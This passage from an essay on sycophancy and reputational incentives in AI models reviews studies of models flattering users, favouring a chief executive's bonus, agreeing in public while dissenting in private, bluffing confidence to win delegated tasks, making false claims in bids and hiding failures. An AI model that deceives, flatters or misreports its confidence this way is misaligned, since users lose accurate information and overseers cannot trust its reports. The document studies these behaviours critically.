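In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices, the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer people would choose:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

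Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping the language model fairly close to its earlier behaviour.

A rater often can't check an answer, so she compares it with what she already believes, like the supervisor in Prendergast's model. This rewards accurate answers when she is well informed, but answers that repeat her mistake when she is wrong.

But a model can tailor its answers to a rater only if it has some hint of what she believes. Suppose 30% of people hold a certain misconception, and every rater chooses the answer she believes. If the raters are not the users, 30% of them prefer the false answer whatever the user wrote, so training favours the true one. If users rate the answers to their own questions, a user who has just stated the misconception always prefers the false answer, so the model learns to tell each user what she already thinks.

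For this reason, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but don't test that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. They also suggest that a rater may choose an answer because it seems kind to the user, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Using independent raters wouldn't remove this motive, which Prendergast's supervisor doesn't have.

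*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, gave early evidence of a bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues report that it found raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The ratings came from Anthropic's data, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

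### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight bias among raters is enough for training to produce a lot of agreement. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × score), where s measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose that before this training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. The two scores then differ by about 0.41, and each unit of s multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time if s is 1, 65% if s is 5 and 94% if s is 10. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, agreement would fall below 1% at s = 10.

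The result also depends on how often the model agrees before training. A model that initially agrees only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at s = 5, because there are so few agreeing answers for training to promote. When some agreeing answers score much higher than others, strong training favours the highest-scoring ones, so it can increase agreement even if raters prefer corrections on average.

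Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the scores that would stop agreement from rising. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.41 from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Such answers are hard to detect reliably, since a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on these prompts and rarer on the others.

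This is good evidence that reward models can drive sycophancy, and that the direction depends on the question. It doesn't show why the original raters preferred agreement. The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so a general taste for flattery can't fully explain the results. The researchers also told the model whether to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from those in ordinary training.

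### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

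The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because OpenAI made several changes at once.

Still, these ratings are the kind most likely to create yes-men. They come from the people who wrote the prompts, who can rate an answer as soon as they read it, before finding out whether it was right. In the earlier yes-or-no example, an agent gains by agreeing if the evaluator is unlikely to learn the truth. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

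Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The new version's future use depended on how much people liked it, just as a person's career can depend on being liked. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model knew or cared about this.

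### Why users come back to a model that agrees

Users may reward agreement more generally. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that they did so 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the results on the study's three sets of prompts.

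On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. These rates exclude answers that took no clear position.

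The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts where the readers' verdict went against the writer. The comparison therefore exaggerates how firmly any one person would have disagreed. But a model that sides with half of these writers is still a poor guide to what other people will think of them.

Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of sycophantic and more critical answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

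This fits the idea that people can mistake agreement for ability. People treated the answer that supported them as the better one, in a setting where they were unlikely to learn that it was wrong. A developer that wants repeat customers therefore has a reason to leave sycophancy in place, or at least little reason to remove it. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do after a single session, not whether they returned. They also give no evidence that the models were trying to bring anyone back.

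### Agreement that came before the ratings

Ratings can't explain all sycophancy, because some of it appears before a model has received any. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and usually train it on preferences after that. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models from these stages.

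They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead, because the count depends on both the sentence's influence and the model's initial confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer 3 times the probability of B, and the sentence multiplies the odds of B relative to the right answer by 4. The model switches to B. After further training, it might give the right answer 20 times the probability of B, while the sentence multiplies the odds of B by 8. The model now keeps its answer, although the sentence influences it more.

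Yao and colleagues therefore measured confidence and influence separately. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training often changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order. A model that has never received a rating can therefore treat a user's opinion as information, much as a careful worker gives some weight to his supervisor's estimate. Not all of this deference is sensible, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

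The models' tendency to back down in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, especially the high-confidence ones. The released versions abandoned more than half of the low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of the highest-confidence ones.

The models gave way even more often when the user named another answer. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor however sure the listener is, so an objection that overturns a weak belief should often fail to overturn a strong one. But the trained versions of OLMo 2 gave up all of their firmest answers, and the released Mistral and Llama 3.1 models gave up nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than a response to evidence. The released Qwen2.5 was an exception, giving up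 only about a quarter of its firmest answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 was another, giving up about half of its answers regardless of its confidence.

The models already tended to give way to a bare objection after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 series, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. Imitating examples can therefore make a model behave like a yes-man before anyone has rewarded it for agreeing. The examples may show assistants readily accepting correction. Developers sometimes have existing models write the examples, so people's approval may still have shaped the examples indirectly.

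The main tests used fairly small models that answered without first reasoning at length, and each conversation had only two turns. Larger models that reason may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that agreeing with a claim in the prompt and giving way to an objection are separate behaviors, and that preference training can make giving way more or less common.

### Serving the boss's bonus

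A subordinate can also favour a boss who hasn't expressed an opinion. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether AI advisers do this when their boss has money at stake. A model advised a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals, whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In each version of the model's instructions, two sentences made it accountable to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. All versions told it to be objective.

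The company's projected income either beat the target by $40,000 or missed it by $30,000. The model then recommended how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or a piece of equipment. Cutting the research or the marketing would raise this year's income enough to earn the bonus, but might hurt the company later. The equipment was a placebo, because accounting rules would spread its cost over later years and cutting it would not help meet the target. Eight models completed 5,757 trials.

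So and Imas scored each recommendation from 0 for full funding to 100 for a complete cut. Putting the bonus at risk raised the scores for research and marketing by 8.1 points among models that reported to the chief executive, 4.3 points among those reporting to the auditor, and 3.5 points among those reporting to the board. It had no detectable effect on scores for the equipment purchase under any reporting line, so the models were responding to the connection between their advice and the target.

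Any adviser might reasonably become more cautious about spending when a company is about to miss its target. The evidence of loyalty is therefore how much larger the response is under the chief executive than under the auditor, which is 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points. This evidence is weak, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.065, two-sided p = 0.129). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gives a difference of 4.2 points (one-sided p = 0.027, two-sided p = 0.055).

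Five of the eight models cut spending by 9.5 to 18.8 points more when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such effect. After pilot tests, So and Imas had chosen the eight to include some models they expected to respond strongly and others they expected to respond less, so the average is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

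A follow-up with four models provides better evidence that it matters whose bonus is at stake. Every model reported to the chief executive, but the bonus was either his or another executive's. The prospect of missing the target increased the cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus was his and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's. The gap of 8.0 points was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 in the predicted direction), and all four models contributed to it.

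However, the follow-up also had a version in which nobody received a bonus and the target was the earnings guidance the company had given its shareholders. The increase here was 13.6 points, so the models did no more for their supervisor's bonus than for a company target. They may have treated the chief executive's target as a company goal and the other executive's as a private matter.

In another follow-up, the models were told exactly how much future value a cut would destroy. The difference between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor rose to 7.8 points, but little of this came from loyalty to the chief executive. When his bonus was at risk, models that reported to him cut spending by only 0.9 points more, while those that reported to the auditor cut it by 6.9 points less. The 7.8 points exclude DeepSeek R1, whose results went strongly the other way. With it included, the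 difference was 4.2 points.

The instructions did not mention the models' own future use. When the chief executive's bonus was at risk, 41% of the explanations addressed to the auditor mentioned it as a consideration. Models trying to impress whoever they reported to should have left it out. Telling models that an external auditor would review their advice did not measurably reduce the effect of the bonus, although the estimate was imprecise.

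Naming the conflict worked much better. When So and Imas told models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice, its effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking models to identify any conflicts themselves reduced the effect by about a quarter, which could have been chance, and reminding them to consider all stakeholders made no clear difference. This suggests that much of the problem was what the models thought their job included. A model deliberately trying to win its supervisor's favor would have less reason to stop when told something it could already see in the documents.

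### Public agreement and off-the-record dissent

An agent that agrees in public and dissents in private comes closer to the usual idea of a yes-man. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) looked for this pattern in ten models. Each model played two people who had reasons to disagree about a promotion, endorsing a climate bill or submitting a scientific paper. In each of five rounds, both characters made a public statement and an off-the-record one, which the prompt described as confidential. Every statement began with a choice between the same two options.

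In some runs, the prompt gave one character a reason to side with the other, such as an earlier favour or a coming evaluation. This character's public and off-the-record choices differed 39.9% of the time in those runs, compared with 2.8% when the prompt added no reason. When the added text gave the character a reason to stand firm, the choices differed 0.5% of the time, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

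The rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a low rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted the pressure, because the pressure may have changed both its public and its off-the-record statements. When Claude Opus 4.6 played a character who would depend on the other character in future, it agreed 36% of the time in public and 27% off the record. With no added reason to agree, both figures were about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and off-the-record choices never differed, and it agreed 33% of the time in both.

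Averaged over the ten models, public agreement was higher with future dependence (53%) than with past favours (44%). Public and off-the-record statements nevertheless differed less often (34% of the time, compared with 46%), because future dependence also brought more of the off-the-record statements into agreement.

An agent that cares only about its future has no reason to repay a favour unless doing so affects that future. The strong response to past favours is therefore evidence against a purely forward-looking motive, but it doesn't rule one out, because a past favour can suggest that the relationship will continue. One model, playing a member of a promotion committee, wrote, off the record, that it had sided with the others partly to "honor my sponsor's influence". Its motive could have been gratitude, a wish for further support, or both.

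The careers at stake belonged to the characters the models were playing. People often defer to a powerful colleague in a meeting and complain about it afterwards, and a model that has learned from human writing can reproduce both the deference and the complaint. It may convincingly play a worried junior researcher without being concerned about its own standing. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not claim that the off-the-record statements reveal what a model really believes. Their experiment shows that models can work out when a person would benefit from agreeing, and write accordingly, without being told to.

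### Habit, role or reputation

A model that agrees out of trained habit should keep agreeing even when nobody will rate its answer and the answer won't affect whether it is used again, like a worker who still repeats his boss's opinions after the firm has abolished the bonus for doing so. If the model learned the habit from people's ratings, the yes-man effect took place in training, and the model can keep agreeing afterwards without expecting a reward. If it learned the habit from example answers, it may resemble Prendergast's worker only superficially.

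A model's behavior in role-play should depend on its character's circumstances. In the scenario about the scientific paper, an experimenter could make the dependent character a professor who is about to retire and will never need the other's help again. A model playing the part well should then disagree more openly in public, even though its own prospects had not changed.

If a model agrees with an evaluator to look competent, how often it agrees should depend on whether she will learn the correct answer, as in the yes-or-no example. An experimenter could test this by telling a model that the evaluator will decide whether to use it again, and varying whether she will see the correct answer first. A model with a career concern should agree less when she will see it, while a model that expects a reward for agreement itself, as under Prendergast's pay rule, has no reason to agree less.

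Mentioning a correct answer might make any model more careful, so the experiment should include a control group that gets the same mention but has no future use at stake. Only an additional change in the models whose future use depends on the decision would point to a career concern. Neither So and Imas nor Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues varied the models' own future use, and trained habits and role-play are enough to explain their results.

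These explanations can also overlap. A model rated by many people may do best by learning to infer what each evaluator believes and how likely she is to discover a mistake. It could then agree selectively, as the theory predicts of an agent with a career to protect. Evidence that training caused a model's sycophancy therefore doesn't rule out a reputational motive, because training may have produced that motive too.

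## Overstating confidence to win the next task

An agent often has to say how sure it is before anyone can check its work. If looking well informed brings more work later, a career concern can distort that statement. Economists call this problem reputational cheap talk, because the adviser's words affect her only through what people conclude about her ability. The theory predicts that some advisers exaggerate what they know and others play it down, depending on how people judge them.

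### Why honest forecasts unravel

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an adviser who doesn't know how able she is. She receives private information and reports on it, and an evaluator later compares her report with the truth.

An adviser may report honestly on a yes-or-no question. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that an able adviser's signal is right 80% of the time and a weak one's 50%, and that she is equally likely to be either. Her signal is then right 65% of the time, and she reports it honestly as long as everyone initially gives "yes" a probability between 35% and 65%. Above 65%, "yes" remains the more likely answer even after a signal of "no", so she says "yes" whatever her signal, and the evaluator learns nothing from her answer.

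*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that full honesty is impossible, except in special cases, when the answer can be any number. An example from economic forecasting explains why. Everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If the two figures are equally precise, her best estimate is 3%.

If she announces 3%, a market that takes her forecast as honest can infer that her research pointed to 4%. She expects growth of about 3%, so research that pointed to 4% would look inaccurate. She would prefer the market to believe that it pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that finding would announce 2.5%, so she announces 2.5%.

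If the market expects this shading, it takes a forecast of 2.5% to mean she found 4%, so she has to announce 2.25% to look as if she found 3%. Each correction halves the weight she puts on her own research, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. She would have a reason to depart from any forecasting rule that let the market work out her exact finding, so in equilibrium her forecasts have to be vaguer.

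In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen construct, the forecaster reveals only whether her research pointed above or below the common expectation. If the initial uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the market can turn "above" into a forecast of 2.56% and "below" into one of 1.44%. These forecasts are right on average, but their error variance is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 1 for the common expectation alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) had already concluded in *Professional Advice* that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its intensity, which a statement of confidence is supposed to convey.

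The forecaster shades her forecast towards the common expectation partly because she doesn't know how able she is. A forecaster who knows she is able may instead exaggerate her disagreement with that expectation, like the managers who contradict their predecessors to show their ability. The forecaster would also be honest if the market committed in advance to judging her only by the size of her error. The problem arises because the market uses everything it knows to work out how good her information was.

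### Why contests reward exaggeration

Some forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest to the truth. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, runs a forecasting survey twice a year and typically writes about the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen model such a contest with a very large number of forecasters, who share the prize if several are right.

The forecaster in the example is most likely to be right if she announces 3%, but most of her rivals announce figures nearer 2%. If she moves slightly above 3%, her chance of being right hardly falls, and she shares the prize with fewer people if she wins. Her rivals reason the same way, so their forecasts spread out too, until nobody gains by moving further.

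Let τ be the precision of her research and ν the precision of the common expectation. The weights on her own research are then as follows:

| | Weight on her own research | Weight if τ = ν | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | τ/(τ + ν) | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| Seeking a reputation in a market that expects honesty | [τ/(τ + ν)]² | 0.25 | 2.50% |
| Winner-take-all contest | [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ]/(2ν) | 0.62 | 3.24% |

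Exaggeration does less harm than vagueness if readers know the rules of the contest. They can divide the extra 1.24 points by 0.62 to recover the forecaster's finding, which was two points above the common expectation, but not if the forecaster reports only "above".

Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the contest model consistent with Bernhardt and colleagues' finding that analysts overshoot the consensus. But a forecaster who sincerely overrates her own research would also overshoot the consensus. Real forecasters may also want both a good reputation and a prize, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two motives in one model.

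### The Confidence Game

When an AI agent forecasts its own success at a task, the forecast affects whether anyone can check it. If the forecast leads a user to do the task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have failed. Arghal and colleagues designed a game with this feature, in which a user is unsure of both an agent's honesty and its ability.

In the main example, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can always complete it herself, but the effort takes away 0.5 of that value. Or she can pay the agent 0.1 and risk a failure, so she gains from delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. Easy tasks succeed 85% of the time and hard ones 15%. An able agent draws an easy task 80% of the time, and a weak one 20%. The agent sees whether its task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence.

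The game has two rounds. An honest agent always reports the truth, and a strategic one maximises

δ × fee in this round + (1 − δ) × fee in the next round

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures its impatience. The user looks only one round ahead, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect and always reports high confidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it is able. Out of 100 tasks, she expects 50 to be easy. She will get high-confidence reports on all of those and on the 25 hard tasks that go to strategic agents. A task reported with high confidence then has a 62% chance of success, just enough for her to delegate it.

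Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in the first round either. If the user believed that even strategic agents reported honestly, she would assume that every high report meant an easy task. She would blame any failure on bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing if it failed. It would even gain some reputation for ability, because able agents draw more easy tasks.

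### When a bluff survives failure

If the user expects strategic agents to report high confidence every time, whether she delegates again after a failed bluff depends on how much she trusted the agent before. If she began with even odds on both traits, one failure lowers the success rate she expects after a high-confidence report from 62% to 45%, and she stops delegating. If she began 90% sure of both traits, the rate falls only from 83% to 78%, and she delegates again.

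An agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, no matter how patient it is. In this example, its reputation can survive even if the user doubts its honesty. A user who is 90% sure that the agent is able, but only 10% sure that it is honest, will still delegate to it after one failure.

Patience matters when a failure would end the user's trust. A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now, but it has an 85% chance of failing and costing the agent the next fee. A low report gives up the present fee and secures the next one, because the user expects only honest agents to admit low confidence. Always bluffing therefore pays if

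δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means a δ above about 0.46. There is also a narrow range of beliefs in which the user would stop delegating even after the agent succeeded. The agent then always bluffs only if it values the present fee more than the next one.

A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time. If it never did, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, and the agent would again lose nothing by bluffing. For example, with a user who starts 70% sure of both traits, a patient agent bluffs on about 93% of hard tasks. At that rate, a failure leaves her indifferent between delegating again and stopping. Making the agent even more patient doesn't lower the rate and only makes her more likely to delegate again after a failure.

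The career concern here discourages overstatement, since the agent is tempted to bluff for the present fee but has a reason not to because it also wants the next one. The forecaster, by contrast, misreported because she cared about her reputation. But the agent's concern for the future doesn't make it honest, even when it cares almost entirely about the next round.

An agent could also misreport by claiming low confidence on an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so the user will read reports this way only if strategic agents are common enough to offset them. Arghal and colleagues show that under-reporting therefore occurs only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest, whatever the fee and the value of the task.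 When under-reporting occurs in equilibrium, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't honestly mistake a hard task for an easy one. They combined 25 sets of user beliefs with four values of δ to make 100 states. In each state, they showed the model an easy task and a hard task 20 times each.

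The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, where its information indicated that it would probably fail. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 states, but it bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 states with the most impatient agent and a user willing to trust it, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff every time, and the model bluffed 72% of the time.

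The model also became more willing to bluff when δ rose from 0.45 to 0.65, as the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation one failure would ruin. But its bluffing rose just as sharply when its reputation was safe, where the theory predicts that it would always bluff, whatever the value of δ. The model seems to have been too pessimistic about the user. Before each choice, it stated the payoff it expected from each report. In states where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, these payoffs implied only a 68% chance that she would. Where its next fee was safe, the model expected to receive only 44% of it on average. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

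The model's stake in future use came from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues told the model, "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", instructed it to maximise its total weighted payoff, and said that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. Their experiment therefore shows how a model pursues such a stake when its instructions supply one, and that this model will mislead a user to do so. It doesn't show that the model has this stake unprompted.

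Some of the model's behaviour looks more like acting out a role than weighing fees. In one version of the prompt, which gave the payoffs but not the user's aims, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth. It then claimed low confidence on easy tasks, which made no strategic sense. In five fuller versions, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56%, the headline figure, to 86%, depending on the explanations and instructions in the prompt. Testing a version that kept the fees but dropped the label "strategic" and the instruction to maximise would help show how much of the bluffing came from the role.

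In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues asked the model 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, both on their own and as part of the game, and had it judge its chances of being right. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers. Outside the game, the model was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.822 and an accuracy of 0.726. In the game, its confidence rose to 0.858 and its accuracy fell to 0.665, so the gap doubled from 0.096 to 0.192. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the drop in accuracy, and the rest came from higher confidence. They could not establish why the answers got worse.

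The model's confidence reports were less informative in the game, which is clearer evidence of distorted reporting. The model was on average 0.285 more confident when it was right than when it was wrong if asked plainly, but only 0.139 more confident in the game. Answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right 87% of the time when it was asked plainly and 74% of the time in the game. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0. This clustering resembles the vague reports that Ottaviani and Sørensen predict, although a model might also round its answers for other reasons.

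### What the bluffing costs the user

Bluffing at this rate can cancel the user's entire gain from delegating. Suppose she has 100 tasks, half of them easy, and every agent is strategic. If the agents reported honestly, she would delegate the 50 easy tasks and gain an average of 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. If they bluff on 56% of the hard tasks, she also delegates 28 of those and loses an average of 0.45 on each, or 12.6 in total. She ends up slightly worse off than if she had no agent.

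Knowing how often the agents bluff doesn't help her, because the bluffing has removed the information she would have used to decide which tasks to delegate. A task reported with high confidence now has slightly less than a 60% chance of success, so the best she can do is ignore the reports and do all the work herself.

Arghal and colleagues did a fuller calculation across all 100 states, with a mix of honest and strategic agents that matched the user's beliefs. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. Missing information accounted for 71% of that loss. She could have avoided the other 29% if she had known how strategic agents report.

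A larger share of able agents reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off without them unless at least 64% are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain. When more than 73% are able, a user who understands the agents' reporting strategy but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes everything they say.

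About two-thirds of the 68% loss falls in the second round, where Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence instead of testing the model. In the first round, the model bluffed less than the theory predicted, so the assumption may exaggerate the loss. But the 68% figure comes from the least harmful prompt they tried, and a trusting user lost 85% of the gain under the most harmful one.

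### Overconfidence without a reputation to protect

A model may also overstate its chances because it misjudges them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

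Exaggerating gave a model no financial advantage here, since overestimating its chances would lead it to accept contracts it couldn't fulfil. Yet every model remained overconfident, even after seeing itself fail about half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so they lost potential profit because the estimates were wrong. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts as their failures mounted.

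This is good evidence that much of the overconfidence was error rather than strategy, although training on people's ratings could have made confident claims a habit. In a separate test on single coding tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models. Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models they tested, the newest being GPT-5.1.

The tone of a prompt can also change how sure a model sounds. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude consistently raised the stated confidence of three fairly small models and weakened its connection to their internal probabilities. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the Confidence Game, gave more confident wrong answers when the prompt praised competence and fewer when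 it praised caution. A model may treat such praise as an instruction about style, so a test of career concerns also needs to keep the tone the same.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents bid for a client's work in 50 scenarios, with winning the job as their explicit goal. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and delivery times, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. The agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions, depending on the model, although their instructions didn't mention deception. GPT-4o also judged which claims were false, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

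Each model then reviewed one session and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. The revised bids may have been more persuasive in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra false claims won the extra contracts. When the researchers steered the revisions towards honesty, some models still won often, but they continued to make false claims in about 40% of their turns. Like the Confidence Game, the experiment shows what models do when someone tells them to compete for work.

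A market can reward overconfidence even if no agent is trying to win. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 software tasks and didn't tell them that anything depended on the answer. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini's average estimate was 92.9%, while GPT-5.2's was 63.2%.

Fradkin and Krishnan turned these estimates into bids in simulated auctions. The bid was the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even:

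bid = [computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)] ÷ p

Here p is the model's estimated chance of success, and $2 is the penalty for failure. Each model bid alone and won if its bid was below a randomly chosen maximum price between $0 and $1. If computing were free, a model with an estimate of 0.93 would bid about $0.15, while one with an estimate of 0.63 would bid $1.17, which could never win. A model with an accurate estimate of 0.81 would bid about $0.47.

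Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work. The auctions would not have corrected Gemini's overconfidence, because Gemini earned the largest actual profit, about 30 cents a task, while GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent.

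## Hiding failure when continued use is at stake

An agent can overstate its confidence before a task, and if it fails, it can still look competent by hiding the failure. It can leave the failure out of its report or present something else as a success. Evaluators may know that agents do this and discount good news accordingly, but agents may still hide their failures.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

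Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed why scepticism may not help. It considered managers who raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. A manager might spend less on client service, or charge high prices when lower ones would win future customers. Investors see the higher earnings but not what she gave up to get them.

A firm's natural earnings, before any manipulation by its manager, consist of a lasting part that drifts at random and a temporary part. Investors can't see either part, so they forecast from the earnings record, as employers do with Fama's manager. The manager can secretly add b to this year's earnings by giving up c(b) next year. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return shareholders require, and each further dollar costs more. The firm is therefore worth most if she borrows nothing from next year's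 earnings.

But she is about to sell a fraction π of her shares, so she also cares about today's share price. She borrows until the last dollar costs her firm

c′(b) = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × (1 + πα ÷ r)

next year. Here α is the weight that investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. It equals 1 − μ* in Holmström's model of changing ability.

Suppose the firm's natural earnings are $100 million a year, r is 10% and α is 0.5. The manager owns the whole firm and will sell 12% of it after collecting this year's earnings. The formula implies that she borrows until the last dollar borrowed costs $2 the next year. If c(b) = 1.1b + 0.045b², in millions, she borrows $10 million every year and gives up $15.5 million the year after. The firm then earns $94.5 million a year. Investors expect this and correctly infer natural earnings of $100 million, but the firm still loses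 $5.5 million a year, which lowers its value from $1,000 million to $945 million.

If the manager stopped borrowing from future earnings for a year, earnings would be $10 million lower than investors expected. They would take this as bad news about the business, cut their forecast by $5 million a year and value the firm at $50 million less. She would lose $10 million in earnings and $6 million on the shares she sold. Her remaining 88% of next year's extra $15.5 million is worth only $12.4 million today, so stopping would cost her $3.6 million. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't borrow and investors didn't expect them to, but if investors trusted a manager not to borrow, she could gain by doing so.

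The economist Michael Jensen blamed such short-sightedness partly on managers who held too little stock in their companies. In Stein's model, caring more about the current share price makes the problem worse. A manager may care about it partly because a takeover would force her to sell at that price. If π rose from 12% to 24%, she would accept a cost of about $3.18 on the last dollar.

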